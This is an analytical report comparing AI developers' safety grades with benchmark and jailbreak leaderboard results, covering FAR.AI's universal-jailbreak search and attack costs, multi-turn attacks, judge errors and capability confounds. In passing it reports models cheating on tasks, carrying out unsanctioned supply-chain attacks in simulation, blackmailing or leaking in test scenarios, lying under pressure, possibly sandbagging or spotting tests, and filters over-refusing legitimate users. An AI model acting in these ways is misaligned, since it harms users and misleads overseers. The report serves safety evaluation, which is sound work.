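| Developer and model | Average of five grades | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) |
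|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
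| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Without Meta, the grades split into two widely separated groups. Three developers average 1.94 or more, and five average 0.54 or less. The order within the lower group depends on very small differences.

### How well do the grades predict the tests?

FLI does not calculate a correlation between its grades and the tests. The correlations that follow are new arithmetic based on its tables. The method is to rank the eight developers by average grade and again by test score, take the difference d between each developer's two ranks, and combine the differences in Spearman's formula:

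ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

On the CAIS suite, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second both times, so their differences are zero. Google DeepMind ranks third on grades and sixth on the tests, which adds 3² = 9. The eight squared differences sum to 14.5, and the formula gives 1 − 87/504, or 0.83. (The results below include a small correction for ties.)

| Suite | Five grades, all eight developers | Five grades, without Mistral | Overall score, all eight developers |
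|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| TrustLLM | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| CAIS | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

All four correlations in the first column are positive, so developers with better grades tend to have better test results. With eight cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that one at least that strong, in either direction, would occur less than one time in twenty if grades and test results were unrelated. Only the CAIS correlation reaches that threshold. But testing four suites makes it more likely that at least one will reach it by chance, and a standard correction for this raises the threshold above 0.83, which the CAIS correlation narrowly misses (0.826 before rounding).

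Mistral raises every correlation because it comes last on every suite and is tied for the lowest average grade. Without it, the correlation between grades and AIR-Bench scores disappears, and none of the other three correlations is significant among the remaining seven developers.

The last column uses the overall score, which includes Current Harms. The AIR-Bench correlation doubles, from 0.29 to 0.59, and the TrustLLM correlation rises to 0.74. Circularity could explain these increases, but not the slight falls in the other two correlations. Both the rises and the falls are mainly due to xAI, which drops from fourth to sixth among the eight developers. Reviewers gave it an F in Current Harms, largely because of reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors and other non-consensual images. The drop brings the grades closer to the order on AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, where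 xAI does poorly, and takes them further from the order on CAIS, where it does well. The Current Harms grades alone have a correlation of only 0.58 with the CAIS scores, even though reviewers had those scores in front of them when they graded that domain.

Averaging the letter grades also affects the result. Alibaba is 0.14 ahead of Z.ai on the five-grade average, but Z.ai is 0.01 ahead in the overall scores. If the two swapped places in the ranking by five-grade average, the HELM correlation would fall from 0.72 to 0.60.

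Some of the test scores also look wrong. Gemini's HELM average is 0.87, but its score on one of the five components, a social bias test called BBQ, is 0.00. Counting that zero gives an average of 0.70, so the 0.87 is right only if someone left BBQ out for Gemini while including it for everyone else. The zero is also suspicious, because a model that guessed at random on BBQ's multiple-choice questions would get about a third of them right. BBQ requires an exact match with the correct answer, so Gemini may have given correct answers in a format the scoring didn't accept. Mistral's 0.14 on the same test may have a similar cause.

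Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 can't be right, because its four components range from 0.81 to 0.85 and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Gemini's average is identical to Grok's in both tables, so this may be a copying error. Stanford's public leaderboards, the source of both sets of scores, would show which figures are correct.

These errors noticeably change the correlations. Either counting Gemini's zero or dropping BBQ for all eight developers lowers the HELM correlation from 0.72 to 0.53. Replacing Gemini's AIR-Bench average with the mean of its parts raises that correlation from 0.29 to 0.41. One wrong entry would have little effect in a comparison of hundreds of developers.

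The CAIS suite has the strongest link to the grades, but the link varies widely between its tests. The correlation with the five-grade average is 0.92 for attacks on AI agents (over seven developers, since Alibaba has no score), 0.85 for overconfidence on difficult exam questions and 0.81 for refusing hazardous virology questions. It is only 0.44 for deception in text-based games, 0.36 for lying under pressure and 0.14 for causing harm in text adventures. So the grades track resistance to misuse fairly well and a model's own conduct much less. The high figure for overconfidence is harder to attribute to safety investment, because a more capable model's confidence may match its accuracy better.

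The suites don't agree closely with one another either. Their pairwise correlations range from 0.47 (HELM and AIR-Bench) to 0.77 (TrustLLM and AIR-Bench). Since HELM and AIR-Bench correlate at only 0.47, we shouldn't expect grades for policies and disclosure to correlate at 0.9 with both.

### Developers that don't fit their grades

Alibaba is the clearest exception. It has a D- overall, no published safety framework and an F in Risk Assessment, yet its model has the highest HELM score, 0.98. The model refuses nearly every harmful request in that suite, including those with jailbreaks. Reviewers called Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected.

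On the CAIS virology test, however, the same model fails to refuse 99.5% of the questions. Specialists judged these expert-level questions too hazardous to answer, although similar knowledge is useful in legitimate research. Many of them probably sound dangerous only to a virologist. HELM's requests are more obviously harmful, and the suite dates from 2024, so developers have had time to train their models on similar ones. Alibaba's results are consistent with a developer that has taught its model to recognise plainly harmful requests, which takes less investment, but has done little about expert questions.

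Alibaba's CAIS average of 56.3 is also flattering, because it covers only five of the six tests. It omits agent red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI agent misbehave. The developers outside the top three score between 75.8 and 90.9 on that test, among the worst results in the suite. A score in that range would raise Alibaba's average to between 59.6 and 62.1 and move it from fifth place to sixth or seventh.

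xAI is an exception in the same direction. With an F overall and perhaps two or three safety staff, it still comes third on the CAIS suite, ahead of Google DeepMind. It fails to refuse 43.9% of the virology questions, close to Anthropic's 42.3% and far better than OpenAI's 84%. It also causes the least harm in text adventures. This seems hard to square with FAR.AI's finding that a later Grok model could be broken for $58, but the two results concern different kinds of safety. Grok 4.3 declines many hazardous questions when someone asks them directly, and on agent red-teaming, where someone is actively trying to get round its safeguards, it scores 90.1. Training a model to decline direct questions may be cheap enough for a very small team, while making it withstand an attacker may not be.

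Google DeepMind does worse than its grades suggest. It ranks third on the five-grade average but sixth on the CAIS suite, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro fails to refuse 99.5% of the virology questions, as does Alibaba's model. It also has the second-worst score for lying under pressure. Newer tests confirm that its position depends heavily on what is tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to compromise with instructions hidden in the material they read, but that its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on tasks at a rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best model.

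Z.ai has the highest score on AIR-Bench, 0.94, and the lowest on XSTest, 0.46, where the other developers score at least 0.75. Over-refusal would explain both scores, but it wouldn't explain why Z.ai also has the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, another part of HELM, which consists of plainly harmful requests. Whatever the cause, an analyst who used AIR-Bench as the measure of safety would conclude that Z.ai has the safest model of the eight, even though it has an F in three domains.

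### What eight developers can show

The correlations vary so much because eight is a very small number of cases. Suppose the calculation gives a correlation of 0.6. To find the range of true values compatible with it, statisticians first convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½·ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.69

The standard error on that scale is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.45 for eight developers. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.18 to 1.57, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.9. So a result of 0.6 is compatible with grades that predict test results very well, but also with better grades going with slightly worse test results.

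A study would need about 20 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. Stelling and colleagues name 20 companies: the twelve whose frameworks they scored, six that promised a framework but never published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which neither promised nor published one. An analyst would have to grade and test all of them, from OpenAI to much smaller companies such as Magic. Testing more models from the same eight developers would add little, because each developer has only one set of grades.

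Even a precise correlation would not give the return on investment, because it measures how closely two rankings match and not how far apart the developers are. On TrustLLM, seven of the eight models score between 0.57 and 0.62. If grades predicted that order perfectly, a developer that moved from the bottom of the seven to the top would gain only 0.05. Like written policies, grades also have no natural unit. Google DeepMind could raise its Governance grade with little effort by publishing a whistleblower policy, but raising its Existential Safety grade might take years of research.

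The eight developers are also not independent of each other. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai work under the same Chinese regulations, and FLI attributes their ratings largely to that regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. The regulations may also affect how readily their models refuse certain requests. If the three together provide only as much information as one company, there are effectively six cases, and the interval around a correlation of 0.6 widens to between −0.4 and 0.95.

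## What do shared jailbreak and misuse leaderboards show?

The leading developers' models behave similarly when asked directly for dangerous help, because they nearly always refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, tested four flagship models on 360 harmful requests, ten times each, without any jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never complied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one request, and xAI's Grok 4.5 complied with 15, or about 4%. The models differed more when FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

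Cisco, which sells AI security products, found a similar pattern in 15 closed models. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When testers could continue the conversation after a refusal, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18% to 73%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

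If every developer already scores 96% or better on a refusal benchmark, investing more in safety can't raise their scores by much, even if it makes their models safer. Scores differ more when the models are attacked, so a link between investment and scores would be easier to see.

### How FAR.AI ran the test

FAR.AI covered five fields with 72 requests each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each field, half the requests are technical and harmful whatever the motive, and half openly state a harmful aim. Outside specialists reviewed the technical requests.

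The jailbreaks came from a toolkit of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Every model was tested on the same 1,500 attacks.

Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested them in three rounds. To advance, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field in the first round, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones in the second. FAR.AI then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that field and counted an attack as universal for that model and field if it reached the 75% threshold.

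| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be due to chance in the random draw. The expert's attacks were far more effective than the random ones, and 77% of them were universal for Grok in at least one field. But the two kinds of attack mostly worked best on the same models and fields. Across the ten combinations of those two models with the five fields, their success rates have a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random search therefore seems to be a fair guide to where a skilled attacker would succeed, at least on models that are easy to break.

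### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are the money FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found that were universal in at least one field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. This contradicts the technical report, in which neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

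Timm and colleagues also estimate what a more economical attacker would spend, one who stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on about 100 requests, enough to establish whether each attack is reliable. Suppose an attempt costs five cents, one in eight candidates passes the screening, and one in 16 is universal. Testing a candidate then takes about 20 attempts on average, and the whole search costs about $16. The full formula also raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

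On this measure, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four fields where it broke, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. The choice of measure can reverse the order of the fields by cost. Cyber is Grok's cheapest field to break on the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four weak fields for the economical attacker, at $206.

When FAR.AI found no universal attack, it could put a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If a share p of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in n random tries would be about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three attacks in 1,000 are universal, and that an attacker would need more than 333 tries on average to find one. It puts the cost of that search at $14,200.

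The bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried 10,000 and none had worked, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same models. The bound also can't separate Anthropic from OpenAI, because FAR.AI reports $14,200 for both. It reports the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the price per attempt should differ between models.

Another problem is that a developer that doubled the price of its model would also double the cost of breaking it, without improving any safeguards.

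FAR.AI varied its assumptions and always got the same order, with Grok the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini and then the two unbroken models. A leaderboard needs only that order, but an estimate of the return also needs the size of the gaps. Using the headline costs, the crude estimate of b from Anthropic and xAI was 1.3 to 1.5 or more. With the economical attacker's median cost for Grok, $164, it falls to between 1.1 and 1.2. If the attacker skips the screening, Grok's median cost rises to $925, the bound for Claude stays the same, and b falls to about 0.7. Comparing success rates instead of dollars, at a ratio of at least 21 to one, gives 0.7 to 0.8. These estimates of b are all minimum values, since nobody knows what breaking Claude Fable 5 would cost.

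### What the test leaves out

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to refine the attack. FAR.AI left them out because running them at this scale would be too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The two clean results are therefore the most likely to change under a harder test.

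Leaderboard results would probably change with longer testing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with most of the leading developers. His team eventually broke every frontier system it tested, although dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder. If every model breaks in the end, safety investment increases the time and resources an attacker needs, and a count of zero successful attacks only means that the test stopped too early to measure that increase.

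Reasoning settings can also change how developers rank. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak. When Cisco turned on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in longer conversations fell from 88% to 43%. That moved Grok from the least safe of the 15 models to ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

FAR.AI also tested only what happens in the conversation. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour and vet people who want access to advanced capabilities. A company that closes an attacker's account after 50 suspicious requests may be well protected in practice, even if its model would comply with the 51st.

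A count of jailbreaks also doesn't show how much each one matters. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The rating scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. FAR.AI's test covers breadth and ease of discovery quite well. It checks whether an answer is specific and relevant but not whether it is correct, so it gives little evidence about added capability.

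### Do other tests give the same order?

In Cisco's longer conversations, attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against Anthropic's models, 25% against GPT-5.4, 73% against Gemini 3 Pro and 88% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The results match FAR.AI's order, with older models and attacks that respond to refusals. They also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which FAR.AI's test could not do. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, about 8%, despite doing rather badly on single messages.

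Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run 19 public competitions and uses participants' attacks to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often one attempt gets past the safeguards of each of 54 models against chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, the rate for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

Both rates look small, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 25% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 69% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that stops one will often stop similar ones. Google still trails OpenAI in newer models and on a different test, but by much less than in FAR.AI's results.

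F5, another security company, got different results. In its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 comes third with 93.31, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 93.05. xAI may have improved its safeguards since Grok 4.5, so this doesn't directly contradict FAR.AI's findings. The result for GPT-5.5 is harder to reconcile. F5 gave it only 65.35 in May 2026, about 30 points below GPT-5.4, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it a few weeks later. Part of the reason may be that the tests measure different things. A model that occasionally fails against many different attacks could have a poor average score without having a universal jailbreak.

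Jailbreaks also change how models rank in broader tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with and without five kinds of jailbreak. Meta's Llama models looked robust when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised the success rate of harmful requests by anywhere from several-fold to orders of magnitude. Anthropic's Claude models remained robust, and some did better under attack. In an overall ranking of 18 models across 20 areas of safety, Claude led, with the DeepSeek and GPT models close behind. Claude's rank fits Anthropic's safety grade, but DeepSeek ranked high despite an F from the Future of Life Institute.

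### Why MLCommons cannot rank the leaders

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures the effect of an attack directly. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put the same 264 requests to each model twice, first plainly and then in the form of a jailbreak. They call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

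Across eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose most for the requests that models refuse most reliably when asked plainly. For violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%.

The gap was larger in the three smaller models, where it averaged about 21 points. If each model counts equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, and three of them did give fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those three may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated judge may have been unable to read their replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

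All eight models are open-weight. MLCommons chose them mainly by number of downloads, and it left out closed models because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing and because it could not control what their developers did with its secret prompts. Anthropic and xAI therefore do not appear. OpenAI and Google appear only through GPT-OSS and Gemma, which the testers ran without the filters that protect ChatGPT or Gemini. A good score for Gemma partly reflects how Google trains a model to refuse, but it doesn't measure the safeguards FAR.AI broke.

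### When the judge is wrong

Language models decide whether an attack worked, because there are hundreds of thousands of responses, too many for people to read. FAR.AI compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses, but it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks.

These misses can keep a successful attack below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If they were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on 98% of requests to reach the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because FAR.AI counted ten universal jailbreaks for biology in an earlier Grok model. Still, finding none for biology in Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than finding none would be in cyber, where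 the judge missed only 11% of successes.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. They could check this only for Gemini and an earlier Grok, where the judge missed similar shares of successful jailbreaks. The 200 responses they labelled from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no successful jailbreaks. That is reassuring about those models, but it also means the judge's miss rate for them couldn't be measured.

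The MLCommons judge errs mostly in the other direction. On human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because even perfectly safe models would then be scored at least 37.9% unsafe, and the reported figure under attack is 18.65%. The labelled responses must have been unusually hard to judge, so an analyst can't use these error rates to correct the scores.

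### Over-refusal and training to the test

All of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this problem by pairing each of its roughly 1,010 adversarial requests with a harmless one, and it reports both how much harmful help a model gives and how often it refuses the harmless requests. An estimate of returns based only on FAR.AI's results would include the benefit of blocking attackers but not the harm of refusing legitimate users, such as chemistry students.

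A filter could block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose one biology conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops all of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one. In July 2026 Anthropic added a filter for requests that seek software vulnerabilities or code to exploit them. According to F5, Anthropic reports that this filter blocks a known jailbreak in more than 99% of tests, but acknowledges that it also blocks some legitimate coding requests.

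Developers can also train their models on the tests. Maple and colleagues point out that a model could learn to recognise the form of a known jailbreak and refuse it even when the request inside is harmless. This would raise the score with little effort but do little against a new attack. MLCommons therefore keeps its attacks secret, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. FAR.AI's scores are more vulnerable to this problem because it gave developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. Sharing the report was responsible, but a better score in the next edition may partly reflect repairs to those particular weaknesses.

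### Staff and grades beside the jailbreak results

The table compares the four developers covered by FAR.AI by staff numbers, grades and jailbreak results. The staff figures come from web searches and unsourced reports, so they have all the problems of those sources.

| Developer | Safety staff, March 2026 | FLI grade, July 2026 | Plain harmful requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, random and expert | Cost of finding one |
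|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | C+ (2.66) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| OpenAI | About 200, unconfirmed | C (2.28) | 1 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Google DeepMind | No separate figure | C (2.01) | 1 | 249 | $278 |
| xAI | 2 or 3, unconfirmed | F (0.65) | 15 | 448 | $58 |

The order matches the grades exactly, but with only four developers this is weak evidence of a link. If results were unrelated to grades, Anthropic and OpenAI would still share first place, with Google DeepMind third and xAI fourth, one time in 12.

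xAI, with the fewest known safety staff and the model that is cheapest to break, fits a story of returns to investment. Google DeepMind does not. Its grade is close to OpenAI's, but its result is much closer to xAI's. A line through xAI and Anthropic, with staff and cost both in logarithms, would predict a cost of $278 for a company with no more than about nine safety staff. Google DeepMind almost certainly has several times that many. If the doubtful figure of 51 were right, the line would predict a cost of at least $4,000.

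The model's age doesn't explain the shortfall. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same week as Gemini, it tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either.

Priorities are a better explanation. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. The next table averages these rates across FAR.AI's two sets of requests and adds the economical attacker's costs.

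| Field | Anthropic, blocked | OpenAI, blocked | Google DeepMind, blocked | Google DeepMind, cost | xAI, blocked | xAI, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | Above $14,200 | 82% | Above $14,200 |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

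Google DeepMind blocks nearly everything in biology, the one field where random search failed to break its model, and almost nothing in the other four. Differences in total investment can't explain this pattern, because the company, its staff and the model are the same in all five fields. It looks as if Google DeepMind can build a strong safeguard and has chosen to build one for biology. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, takes a similar view of the industry in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), saying that some developers have built defences against much of the problem and others have not.

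Early blocking is only part of the defence, though. OpenAI blocks few plain requests about chemicals or explosives, yet its model withstood attacks in both fields, so other safeguards must have protected it. xAI blocks 39% of plain chemical requests, but chemical is still its cheapest field for the economical attacker.

The biology result also doesn't fit the story about xAI. No universal jailbreak was found for xAI, which has perhaps two or three safety staff, or for Anthropic, which has 119. The judge's misses may make xAI's result look better than it is, and adaptive attacks might reveal a difference between the two companies. But if the result holds, even a tiny team can make misuse much harder in one field, perhaps by using defences that other companies have already described. Extra staff would then matter mainly for covering more fields and withstanding better attackers.

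Another possible explanation is that developers differ in how much inconvenience they will impose on users. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request in every field, which suggests a low threshold for blocking, and a low threshold also blocks more harmless requests. Google DeepMind may have the staff and technology to do the same but prefer not to turn legitimate users away. FAR.AI didn't test harmless requests, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from a difference in priorities.

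The distinction matters for anyone who wants to use b. A company that cares a lot about misuse will probably hire more safety staff and also tolerate more complaints from users. Its willingness to block is then a confounder, and part of the apparent return on staff comes from a stricter setting. If Google DeepMind doubled its safety team but left its filters as they are, Gemini might be hardly any harder to break. If it extended its biology safeguards to the other four fields, Gemini might become much harder to break with few new staff, but the change would use more computing power and annoy customers.

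## How much of the difference between developers is capability?

Like a developer's willingness to block requests, capability confounds the comparison, because richer developers tend to have both larger safety teams and more capable models. If capability affects safety scores, part of the gap between two developers' scores would exist even if they had invested equally in safety.

### Why capability could raise or lower a safety score

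A more capable model understands requests better, so it may notice a harmful aim behind innocent wording. It can also follow more complicated rules about what to refuse. Its filters may improve as well, since developers often build them from language models. When Cisco turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, attacks in longer conversations succeeded about half as often, which fits this account.

But capability also helps attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that more capable systems may be easier to attack if their defences don't keep up, because a strong model can understand messages that a weaker filter can't. A strong model also gives more useful help once its safeguards fail, so it does worse on tests that score the quality of harmful answers.

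Stronger models sometimes do worse on safety than weaker ones from the same company. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the standard V3.2. They see this as a trade-off between reasoning and safety, though the cause may instead be that DeepSeek did less safety training on the specialised version. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

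Capability can also raise a safety score without making a model safer, because models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Suppose two models would each give harmful help in 10% of real cases, but the stronger one recognises half of the test requests as tests and refuses all of those. It would fail only 5% of the test and look twice as safe as the other. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Extra refusals during a safety test would be harder to catch, because testers hope to see refusals.

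### How large the bias could be

Suppose an analyst measures safety S, the logarithm of investment I and capability C in standard deviations, and the truth is

S = b·I + c·C + u

where u is unrelated to the other two. If the analyst leaves capability out, the estimated return becomes

b + c·ρ

where ρ is the correlation between investment and capability. A developer one standard deviation above average in investment will on average be ρ standard deviations above average in capability, and the extra capability changes its safety score by c·ρ.

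Suppose the true return b is 0.2 and ρ is 0.7. If capability raises safety with c = 0.5, the analyst estimates a return of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, nearly three times the true return. If capability lowers safety with c = −0.5, the estimate is −0.15, and the analyst concludes that safety investment makes models less safe.

Including capability in the equation removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise. When ρ is 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation in investment, so the analyst needs about twice as many developers to get the same precision, if the scores are equally noisy.

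Estimating ρ would require investment figures that developers don't publish. The correlation between capability and safety scores is easier to measure, and in this model it equals c + b·ρ. That would be 0.64 in the first example and −0.36 in the second, so data on AI systems can at least show whether either extreme is realistic.

### Which safety benchmarks were capability tests?

*Safetywashing* (2024) is the best-known early study of this correlation. The title means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark results that varies most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark,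 scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality, judged to match human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, also used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
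| Three jailbreak tests | Harmful requests under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the first five rows behaved like more capability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study behaved this way, which means a developer could raise its score on them just by training a larger model. MT-Bench scores rose with capability because people prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model to please people also makes it more capable. GPQA has since become a standard measure of capability.

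The bottom row has the opposite problem because WMDP counts knowledge of hazardous subjects as unsafe. A more knowledgeable model therefore scores worse unless its developer removes that knowledge. Jailbreak safety also fell with capability, but less clearly. Only one of the three jailbreak tests reached the rank correlation of about 0.39 needed for significance at the 5% level with 26 models.

How a test is scored can affect its correlation with capability as much as its subject does. BBQ, the social bias test in Stanford's HELM Safety suite, correlated with capability at −0.37 on its ambiguous questions and at 0.77 on its unambiguous ones. Among measures of overconfidence, root mean square calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, while the Brier score correlated at 0.96. The Center for AI Safety's overconfidence test is strongly linked to safety grades, but whether that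 link reflects capability depends on which formula the test uses.

These figures are out of date. They come from models including Llama 2 and Mixtral, and developers have since added filters and new kinds of safety training. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the correlations as training methods change.

### Newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for newer models, including closed ones, in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They measured capability by combining GPQA with MMLU, a general knowledge test. They tested jailbreak safety by putting 50 forbidden requests to each model in three published jailbreak formats. The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was 0.08 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. When they expanded the set to 41 models from 12 organisations, it rose to 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The rise may be due to chance, since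 its interval, from −0.14 to 0.69, includes zero.

More capable models, however, tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between capability and safe conduct was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, and both intervals include zero. If more capable models had recognised these scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason, the correlation should have been positive. Recognising the tests may still have improved some models' conduct, but not enough to make the overall correlation positive.

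Wang and colleagues also show that a model can score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores as safe. Of the 18 models they ran on three of the safety benchmarks, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest GPQA score. On InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can take over an agent, the same model gave a valid response to only 116 of 300 attacks. It resisted 32% of those 116. Its score across all 300 would be 12% if the invalid responses counted as failures and 74% if they counted as successes.

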